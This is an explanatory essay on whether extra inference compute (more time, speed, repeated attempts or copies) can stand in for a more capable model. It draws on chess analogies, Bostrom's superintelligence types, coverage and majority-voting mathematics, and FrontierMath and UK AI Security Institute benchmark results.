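# Can more cognition substitute for better cognition on hard problems?

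## What counts as more cognition and what counts as better

A weaker problem-solver can sometimes match a stronger one by thinking more, which can mean thinking for longer, thinking faster or working alongside many others of its own kind. We can ask how far this works, and what resources it takes, for both people and machines. Suppose a chess club has to choose a move in a difficult position and can ask either a thousand average players or one master. The thousand players do far more thinking in total. They can examine every legal move, follow hundreds of continuations at once and vote. The master examines only a few moves, but usually the ones worth examining, and judges the resulting positions more accurately.

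The thousand players have *more cognition*, which means more thinking of the same kind by players no stronger than before. The master has *better cognition*, which means individual steps, judgements and ideas that are more often good, given the same time and the same number of players. The club can add cognition without improving it by giving an average player a week for the move instead of five minutes (time). In a thought experiment, it could run the player's brain two thousand times faster to fit a week of thought into five minutes (speed). It could also call in more players (number, or *copies* where the players are identical programs).

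Having more time to think is equivalent to thinking faster when the problem stays still, as a chess position does, but not when the world changes in the meantime. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) points out that if a thinker and everything around it speed up together, nothing changes for the thinker. If only the thinker speeds up, it can think more about each observation. That should improve its decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

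The line between more and better cognition is blurrier than these definitions imply. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that give identical answers is more intelligent, and he finds no easy way to draw the boundary. Many chess programs play better moves when they have longer to search. A workable convention is to hold the thinker fixed (the same person with the same training, or the same program) and count any additional cognition as "more". Ten years of chess lessons then don't count as more cognition, because they produce a better player.

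### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a classification on much the same distinction in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", in the definition that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from him. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Speed and numbers are more cognition taken to an extreme, and quality is better cognition taken to an extreme. (A collective can also improve through better organization, which makes no member smarter but wastes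 less of their work.)

Bostrom thinks higher-quality intelligence might solve problems that faster thinking or more thinkers cannot, partly because humans manage intellectual tasks that other animals do not, and the difference doesn't seem to come from speed or numbers. The problems he has in mind have parts so interdependent that nobody can solve them piece by piece or verify the steps separately, and they may require concepts too deep for people to find or use. Adding thinkers wouldn't help because the work can't be divided, and a faster thinker would still be using the wrong concepts. He limits the claim to what each form of intelligence can do directly, because any of the three could, given the chance, build the other two and so indirectly solve the same problems.

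The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the animal comparison two decades earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity". To show what it lacked, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would amount to "any human insight". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) adapts the example, arguing that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess.

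The dog example makes it plausible that a ceiling can exist. It is weaker evidence about people or AI models because a dog, unlike them, cannot write down intermediate results or follow a long procedure that someone else has worked out.

Another of Bostrom's examples shows how easily "more" and "better" cognition are confused. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times the present population. If at least one person in every 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at once. A good part of that gain is better cognition, since a larger population contains rarer minds. A million copies of one average researcher would include no Einstein, so applying evidence about growing human populations to copies of an AI model requires care.

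### What pencil and paper can do

A person who can follow written rules can, in principle, carry out any computation. Alan Turing modelled his 1936 definition of computation on a clerk with a pencil, a finite list of rules and unlimited paper, and nobody has since found a computation that such a clerk could not perform. So if the master's brain works by computation, a patient average player with the full description could work through it by hand and reach the same move. The same goes for any future AI system. On this view, quality superintelligence is only a great deal of speed, a point Bostrom himself raises in a note.

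*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) denies the premise, arguing that humans cannot emulate some computer algorithms, while computers can run any algorithm that a human uses. This is true of actual humans, who make mistakes and have limited lifespans. But it doesn't refute the claim about what is possible in principle, which assumes that the clerk has unlimited time and paper. Mistakes are not a great obstacle either, because the clerk can do each step several times and compare the results.

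A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it writes. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 6,300 years to do the same calculation.

That clerk was given the stronger solver's program, so most of the ability came from the program and the clerk supplied the labour. A weaker solver without the program has to find it. If it can recognize a right answer, it can run every possible program, giving each a share of the time, a procedure that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973. This search is slower than running the right program alone by a factor of about 2^L, where L is that program's length in bits. For L = 1,000, which is about 125 characters of text, the factor is roughly 10^301.

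A beginner who knows only the rules of chess could describe a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. Hutter uses it as his example of an upper bound on intelligence that exists in theory but that real systems can only approach. John Tromp estimates that there are about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and a machine that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to get through them all. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study of how AI might move from human level to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say more generally that brute-force search with more computing power fails on almost everything beyond toy problems, including chess, and they credit the real gains to better ways of searching.

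### An exchange rate with three possible shapes

We should therefore ask how much extra cognition gives the same result as a stated improvement in ability. This amount is the *exchange rate*, and it can change with the size of the problem, as sorting programs show. A crude program compares every item with every other, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better program takes about n log₂ n. Both produce the same sorted list, so the crude program can always match the better one's result if it runs for enough steps. It needs 100 times as many steps on a thousand items, 50,000 times as many on a million, and more than 30 million times as many on a billion.

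For a thinker whose ability stays fixed, the rate could have one of three shapes.

| Shape | Price of each further step up in ability | What a measurement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same multiple every time, say ten times the cognition | Scores rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase |
| Steadily worsening | A larger multiple every time: ten, then a hundred, then ten thousand | Scores keep rising, by less with every tenfold increase |
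| Ceiling | Beyond some step, no multiple is enough | Scores stop rising below the stronger solver's level |

Even if each step multiplies the cognition required by the same factor, the amount grows quickly. If that factor is ten, three steps require a thousand times the original cognition and six steps require a million times.

A worsening rate and a ceiling look alike until someone tries much more cognition. Repeated failure alone can't distinguish them, because a chess player with a one-in-a-million chance of finding the winning move on each try will almost certainly fail a thousand times in a row, just like a player with no chance. Better evidence for a ceiling is a reason why the right answer never comes up. For example, the player might always dismiss the winning move in the first second because it gives away the queen, and would do so again on every later try. The same two solvers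 may also show a constant rate on easy problems and a ceiling on hard ones, so a measurement at one level of difficulty is weak evidence about the next.

Genewein and colleagues explain that the pace of AI progress depends on how capability scales with computing power. If each equal gain in capability requires multiplying computing power, progress could be slow even while computing power grows exponentially, but if capability rises in proportion to computing power, it also grows exponentially. Forecasts of automated AI research depend on the same relationship. They write that adding copies doesn't make any single model more intelligent, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of superintelligence. They also define superintelligence partly by quantity, since their informal standard requires a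 system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years.

Hutter, also an author of that study, was more doubtful in 2012 that adding individuals helps. He wrote that ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, but that it isn't obvious how this scales, and he saw no clear positive correlation between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. The later study resolves only part of this doubt, because human groups gain from specialists who know different things, and it is an open question how far copies of one model can gain in the same way.

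### What an AI model spends

For AI models, cognition can be measured in *compute*, the amount of calculation a computer performs. Developers use *training compute* to build a model, adjusting its parameters over an enormous number of examples. After that the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model uses *inference compute* to answer each question. More training compute, used well, produces a model that is better at each step. More inference compute gives the same model a longer chain of written reasoning, more attempts or more copies. A larger model also uses more compute for every word it writes, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a better model and more use of a cheaper one. The right choice depends on how much inference compute it takes to match the gain from more training compute.

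Inference is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would bring a run that costs $1 billion today down to about $250,000 in six years. They are referring to runs like the one that produced the 2026 proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. At fourfold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 20 months. On a fixed budget, a system with a constant exchange rate of ten would therefore improve its results by the equivalent of one step in ability every 20 months from cheaper computing alone. With the worsening rate in the table, the first step would take 20 months, the second a further three years and four months, and the third more than six years after that. At a ceiling, cheaper computing would not improve the results any further.

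### Checking answers and splitting work

How much extra cognition improves results depends heavily on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A *checker* is anything that does this reliably, such as a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a mathematical proof) or a suite of tests for a computer program. One good answer among a thousand attempts is enough if a checker can identify it. Otherwise somebody has to pick the answer, and picking well takes the same judgement that was in short supply.

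The chess club has no way to check which move is better, so its thousand players vote. If each player independently has a 55% chance of preferring the better of two moves, the majority picks it about 99.9% of the time. If a trap in the position lowers that chance to 45%, the majority picks the worse move just as often. Real players have read the same books and share habits, so their errors are correlated and extra voters help less. Genewein and colleagues raise a related worry about AI systems that improve themselves. Their improvement might stall or degenerate unless ways of evaluating the results improve as fast as the systems do, and nobody yet knows how to make that happen.

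Whether the work can be divided matters just as much. Separate thinkers can do *parallel* work at the same time, as when each of thirty players examines a different first move. In *serial* work, each step depends on the one before, as when one player calculates a long combination of moves. An AI model's written reasoning is serial, since each word builds on the earlier ones, while separate attempts by copies of the model run in parallel.

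Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much adding workers can speed up a job. If a share s of the job is serial, then N equal workers finish it 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker, and never more than 1/s times as fast. When a tenth of the job is serial, a thousand workers are 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million are still just short of ten times as fast. These figures leave out the time workers spend communicating, which would make the speedup smaller.

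Higher speed avoids this limit, because a thinker that runs a thousand times faster also gets through the serial part a thousand times faster. A fast thinker can also replace a team by doing each member's share in turn, although a team of different people may know things that the fast thinker doesn't. A team cannot match the fast thinker on a long chain of dependent steps. Speed does not shorten a wait for something outside the thinker. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the outcomes.

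## Many independent attempts by one model

The simplest way to spend more cognition is to put the same question to the same model many times and keep any answer that passes a check. Language models choose each next word partly at random, so each attempt can take a different route. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

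1 − (1 − p)^N

A model's *coverage* of a problem is the chance that at least one of N attempts solves it. Over a set of problems, coverage is the share that at least one of N attempts solves, also written as pass@N. If each independent attempt has a small chance p of success, an even chance of solving the problem takes about 0.69/p attempts, so halving p doubles the number needed.

### How the price grows with the length of the solution

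Suppose a solution consists of k steps in a row, and an attempt gets each step right independently with probability q. Then an attempt succeeds with probability p = q^k, and the expected number of attempts needed grows exponentially with k.

| Steps (k) | Chance of getting each step right (q) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 710 |
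| 10 | 0.7 | 1 in 35 | about 24 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 727,000 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 1 in 1,250 | about 870 |

The table shows how many times more attempts a model with q = 0.5 needs to match one with q = 0.7. The ratio is 1.4^k for a k-step problem, which is about 29 at ten steps, 840 at twenty and 20 million at fifty. Making up for the difference in ability with more attempts is therefore feasible on short problems but impractical on long ones, even though the weaker model always has some chance of success.

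If the model never takes one of the necessary steps, p is zero and no number of attempts will help. The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because a model that notices some of its mistakes can fix them, and a checker for each step would greatly reduce the compute the search needs.

### Problems of mixed difficulty

A test usually contains both easy and hard problems, so the share still unsolved falls more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if all the problems were equally hard. If every problem had p = 0.5, that share would halve with each attempt, and after ten attempts only one problem in 1,024 would be left. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt still solves half the problems on average, but one in 11 is unsolved after ten attempts and one in 101 after a hundred. (The average of (1 − p)^N over that range is 1/(N + 1).) The first few attempts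 solve the easy problems, and the ones left for later attempts are harder and harder.

After N attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p, the model's chance of success on a single attempt, below about 1/N. If the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to x^α, the unsolved share falls roughly as a power law, N^(−α). Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* for a standard family of difficulty distributions, in which an even spread of p is the case α = 1. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when α is 1 and 16 times as many when α is 1/4. A small α means that the model almost never solves many of the problems. If it has no chance on some of them, coverage levels off at the share it can solve.

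Each doubling of N mainly adds problems with p between about 1/(2N) and 1/N. Coverage therefore rises by the same amount with every doubling only if each of these ranges contains as many problems as the one before. A straight line on a chart of coverage against the logarithm of N reflects the mix of problems as well as the model, and it has to bend eventually because coverage can't exceed 100%. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills and also derives accuracy that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

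The best-known early measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Test suites check the solutions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, built on stronger models, resolved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also resolved more issues than a single attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost less. This comparison favors the weaker model, since the stronger ones would also have gained from extra attempts.

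Brown and colleagues also collected 10,000 attempts per problem from both models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Bay and Yearick calculated from these records that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model was right on 27% of attempts and the 70-billion-parameter model on 48%. After 10,000 attempts, each model had solved 98% of the problems at least once. With enough attempts and a checker to pick out the correct answers, the smaller model could therefore match the larger one on this test.

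### Thirty-two runs on FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October 2025 on much harder problems. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of several hundred original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that the problems typically take a specialist hours or days, and that someone who hasn't done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Protection against guessing matters more when a model gets many attempts. If guesses were right 1% of the time, 32 guesses at each problem would produce correct answers to more than a quarter of them.

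Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, on the 290 private problems in the three lower difficulty tiers. Epoch gave the model ten times the usual limit on tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and in the first run the model never reached it.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling (percentage points) |
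|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | – |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, going to 64 attempts would add another half point and then the gains would stop, so Epoch guessed that coverage would never reach 50%. However, it couldn't rule out that coverage would keep rising extremely slowly.

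Epoch picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved in any run, and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each. All thousand attempts failed. This is strong evidence against success rates of around 1% on these problems, which would have produced about ten successes. It also suggests that lucky guesses contributed little to the other results. But it is weak evidence against success rates of about one in a thousand. If each attempt had a 1/1,024 chance of success, as in the ten-step problem above, there would still be a 38% chance that all thousand failed. Epoch uses the same ten-step example in a note and says it would count such a problem as within the model's reach.

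Other models added fewer solved problems than one might expect. Epoch pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of other models and setups and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run solved.

The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did. It solved 27% of problems on a single attempt, slightly fewer than GPT-5, but 49% when given 16 attempts. It was the only model in the pool with a web search tool, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results. A model that doesn't know such a result may not rederive it in any practical number of attempts, but a model with search can find it in a single attempt.

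Epoch AI estimated that rerunning every model in the pool indefinitely would solve less than 70% of the problems. It allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which left about 20% that the models of the time probably couldn't solve.

### What the faulty problems do to the ceiling

The 10% allowance was much too small. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated an error rate of about one problem in 20. Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released a corrected version in June, the figure was 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones, out of 300 in those tiers.

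If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly scores zero, however often it tries. Faulty problems therefore cap scores regardless of the model's ability. About 43% of the problems in the three lower tiers were faulty, and for 43% of the private ones, no model in Epoch's pool had given an answer marked correct. These two groups may not be the same problems, because a model can sometimes find the intended answer to a badly worded question.

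In the extreme case where every faulty problem was unsolvable, only about 166 of the 290 could have been solved, and GPT-5 solved 134 of those, or 81%. The supposed limit of just under 50% would then mostly reflect errors in the benchmark. Even so, the last 16 attempts would have added only four problems while about 32 sound ones remained unsolved. The diminishing returns look real, but the actual limit is unknown, and measuring it would require repeating the 32 runs on the corrected problems.

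The fairest comparison with a later model uses the old problems, including those with errors. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three lower tiers. One run of a better model thus solved slightly more problems than 32 runs of GPT-5 did together, and reached the level that Epoch had guessed GPT-5 would never reach.

On Tier 4, a separate set of 48 even harder private problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. Epoch ran the standard GPT-5.4 ten times at its highest reasoning setting, and together those runs also solved 38%. One of them solved a problem that no model had solved before, so extra attempts were still solving new problems. For a user who has a way to check the answers, about ten runs of the standard version therefore matched one run of Pro here, though this ratio is rough because there were only 48 problems.

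A better model can raise its score by solving more reliably what earlier models solved occasionally, or by solving problems they never solved. Repeated attempts can replace only the first kind of gain. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. These included 11 of the 13 that some earlier model had solved at least once, and four that none had solved. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 scored 69% on one difficulty level of competition mathematics but solved every problem at least once in four attempts, so its whole shortfall there came from unreliability.

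Scores on the corrected version are far higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 97.6%. By comparison, all models up to GPT-5.4 had together solved only 42% of the old Tier 4, counting all their runs.

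Part of the increase comes from better models and part from the corrections, which raised scores across the board. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on those problems and its results on the ones Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI.

### Choosing an answer without a checker

All these coverage figures depend on having a way to recognize a right answer. FrontierMath has an answer key, but a mathematician with a new question doesn't, and after the model's 32 attempts she may have ten different answers and no proof of any of them. She has to make a *selection*, usually by taking the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency.

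The chess club's vote illustrates the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes an odd number of voters who choose between two options, are each right with the same probability p, and make independent errors. As voters are added, the majority's probability of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101.

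Repeated attempts by one model meet the independence condition on any single problem, since no attempt affects another. Bay and Yearick ran the same small model in five separate sessions and found almost no correlation between attempts beyond what problem difficulty explained (0.0007, where 1 means that attempts always succeed or fail together). But every attempt has the same strengths and blind spots, so p, the chance that an attempt is right, is high on some problems and low on others. Voting makes the model nearly always right where p is high and nearly always wrong where it is low.

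Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40, for an average accuracy of 66%. A majority vote of 100,000 independent jurors who were each 66% accurate on every question would almost always be right. But a majority vote over 100,000 attempts by this model gets the 60 questions right and the 40 wrong, so voting *lowers* its accuracy from 66% to 60%. Coverage rises to 100%, but that is worthless here because anyone can achieve it by answering both yes and no.

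When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. An answer that comes up 30% of the time beats a dozen errors at 5 or 6% each. But if a single error comes up 40% of the time, adding votes makes the right answer less likely to win. One attempt is right 30% of the time, a vote among a hundred attempts is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among a thousand is right less than once in ten thousand tries. With enough attempts, voting solves exactly those problems on which the model's most common answer is right, a limit Bay and Yearick call the *modal ceiling*.

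Their measurements on older, small models show how far this is from coverage. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH-500 is 500 problems selected from MATH.

| Model and test | Attempts per problem | Accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of the vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
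| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On GSM8K, a vote among 10,000 attempts by the smaller model is right less often than one attempt by the larger model. The vote's accuracy has levelled off, so more attempts won't close the gap. But with a checker to identify correct answers, the smaller model solves every problem, so a finite number of its attempts can match one attempt by the larger model.

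On MATH-500, voting accuracy had nearly stopped improving after about 64 attempts. In more than half of the problems that voting got right, fewer than half of the model's attempts were correct, but the right answer still won because the wrong attempts were spread across different answers. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%. On over 40% of all the problems, the model had produced the right answer but voting selected a wrong one.

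Another way to choose an answer is to train a second model to score them all and take the highest-scoring one. A perfect scorer would pick a correct answer whenever there was one, while a scorer that just scored common answers highest would do no better than voting. Brown and colleagues found that both voting and learned scorers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Further training of the model that produces the answers doesn't necessarily increase coverage, because it tends to concentrate the answers on the most common one. When N is large, base models sometimes have higher coverage than their trained versions.

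Bay and Yearick derive a second limit, on how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. It is easy to confuse with the modal ceiling. If ρ is the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts at that problem give as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) attempts at separate, freshly chosen problems, which is never more than 1/ρ. In the Llama-3 records ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, mostly because some problems are harder than others, so 10,000 attempts at one problem gave only as much information as attempts at about two separate problems. A tester who wants a more accurate average should therefore add problems instead of attempts. This limit does not apply to coverage, which reached 98% to 100% in the same records.

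Different models' errors also overlap, so asking several models is a limited way to escape shared blind spots. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Kohli in which nine models acted as judges. The average correlation between the errors of any two was about 0.39, which made the nine worth roughly two independent votes. A mathematician who wrote one of the unsolved Tier 4 problems suggested to Epoch AI how such overlap can arise. He thinks models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. He had to attempt the proof in his own research, and he says a model that did the same might realize that the truth is more subtle.

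## Longer and faster thinking

When a model makes 32 separate attempts at a problem, the last attempt gains nothing from the first 31. The model could instead use the same compute for one long attempt, in which each step can use the earlier ones.

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before choosing that token. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can take more steps by writing out its working. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length before they answer. The working stores intermediate results and lets the model check them, find contradictions and go back. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes short chains of reasoning, which run straight through a few steps, from long ones, which also return to earlier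 steps and try alternatives.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show how much backtracking can matter. They trained small models to find a route through networks in which junctions offer a short path, a long path and a dead end. One model was trained only on shortest routes. It couldn't identify the short branch in advance, and it hadn't learned how to continue after a wrong turn. On the largest networks, the chance of guessing the shortest route at every junction is 1 in 768, so a model that guesses needs about 530 attempts for an even chance of success. A second model, trained on complete searches that included wrong turns, solved every task in one longer attempt.

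A standard model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one, so its total computation eventually grows with the square of the reasoning chain's length. Ten short chains therefore take less computation than one chain ten times as long.

### Problems that need one step after another

Suppose 42 numbered beads form two separate strings of 21, and a list gives every pair of linked beads in random order. A solver is given the middle bead of one string and one end bead from each string, and must say which end bead is on the same string as the middle one. A solver who looks up one bead's neighbours at a time can always find out in 19 look-ups, but Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that one who stops after nine is right exactly half the time. Voting among many such short attempts therefore doesn't help. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a similar puzzle to existing reasoning models, voting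 became useful only once the chains of thought reached roughly a thousand tokens.

A well-organized team that shares notes can solve the puzzle, although separate copies cannot. In the first round, the workers record for every bead which beads are two links away. In each later round they combine their records to double the distance, to four links, then eight, and five rounds cover the whole string.

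Some problems seem to require many steps in sequence, even when a team shares the work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Eight simple rules cover all the cases. A team with one worker per cell can compute a whole row at once, but it can't start the next row until it has finished the current one. Nobody knows a general method for reaching row 1,000 in a few rounds.

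Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if no circuit can solve it with a width that grows only polynomially with the problem's size and a depth that grows only as a power of the size's logarithm. Width is roughly the number of workers, and depth is roughly the number of rounds. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. Rule 110 is a good candidate because a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem solvable in polynomial time. The limit applies to any feasible number of workers. With an unlimited number, each could check a different possible history, with all its steps at once, but a hundred yes-or-no steps would take about 10^30 workers.

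The hypothesis in the title is that reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation contain enough of this structure that adding parallel computation alone won't be sufficient. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers the worst case. Most practical instances may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They extend the argument to mathematics questions by analogy, since a word problem can be drawn as a network of arithmetic steps, like the circuits for which the theory holds. But a school problem has only a few steps, and the theory describes how the required computation grows as problems get longer. Liu and colleagues also cite results where longer chains beat majority voting on four mathematics benchmarks for the same number of tokens. Since voting stops improving at the modal ceiling, that comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of depth.

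### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how longer runs affect performance in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The tests covered command-line tasks (TerminalBench), changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), 12 public FrontierMath problems, expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The institute also included existing results from an overlapping set of models on two cybersecurity tests, one with 71 separate hacking puzzles and one that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

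A run on the five main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the text grew too long, the model summarized the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, the feedback confirmed only that the system had saved the answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

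In both conditions, a run received credit for its best submission, even if the model later replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The scores therefore resemble coverage, and a user with no way to check answers would see a lower solve rate. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
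|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. This raises the figure for TerminalBench, where the raw gain looks as negligible as on SWE-Bench Pro but the budget rose by little more than a third. All six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to fewer than one and a half problems.

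Most unsuccessful runs didn't use up their budget. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of runs ran out of tokens. The researchers stopped another 31% because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, as judged by another model over at least three submissions in a row. Nearly doubling the budget could hardly have helped there, because the models stopped producing new answers well before they reached the token limit. On TerminalBench, where longer runs still improved results, 13% of runs with feedback used up their budget.

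Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing more submissions after the first raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each submission was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

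### Better models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what had improved between older and newer models. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. From the oldest to the newest models, they estimate that reach for tasks of average difficulty grew by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking puzzles and 25 on TerminalBench, but only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three, the growth was concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

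Token use fell less consistently. On hacking puzzles that all the models could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, but token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

On the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally continued to improve. As budgets grow on these tests, a weaker model therefore needs an increasing multiple of a stronger model's tokens to match its score. Suppose two models both score 30% with 100,000 tokens, and each tenfold increase adds 4 points for the older and 12 for the newer. The older model would need 100 times as many tokens to match the newer one's score at a million tokens, and 10,000 times as many to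 match its score at 10 million.

The pattern didn't hold on the other three benchmarks, where the slopes hardly differed between generations. The main comparison covers only six models from two companies, and some of the public FrontierMath problems may have been in the newer models' training data. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a larger model uses more of it per token.

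### One long run or ten shorter ones

The researchers then compared one run that had the whole budget with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved by the ten if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
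| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Below the budget in the last column, a single run did better than several runs sharing the same budget. The question benchmarks don't need long runs, so splitting the budget helps even when it is small. On the other three, the model works with files, programs and tools, and each run needs a lot of tokens before it makes useful progress.

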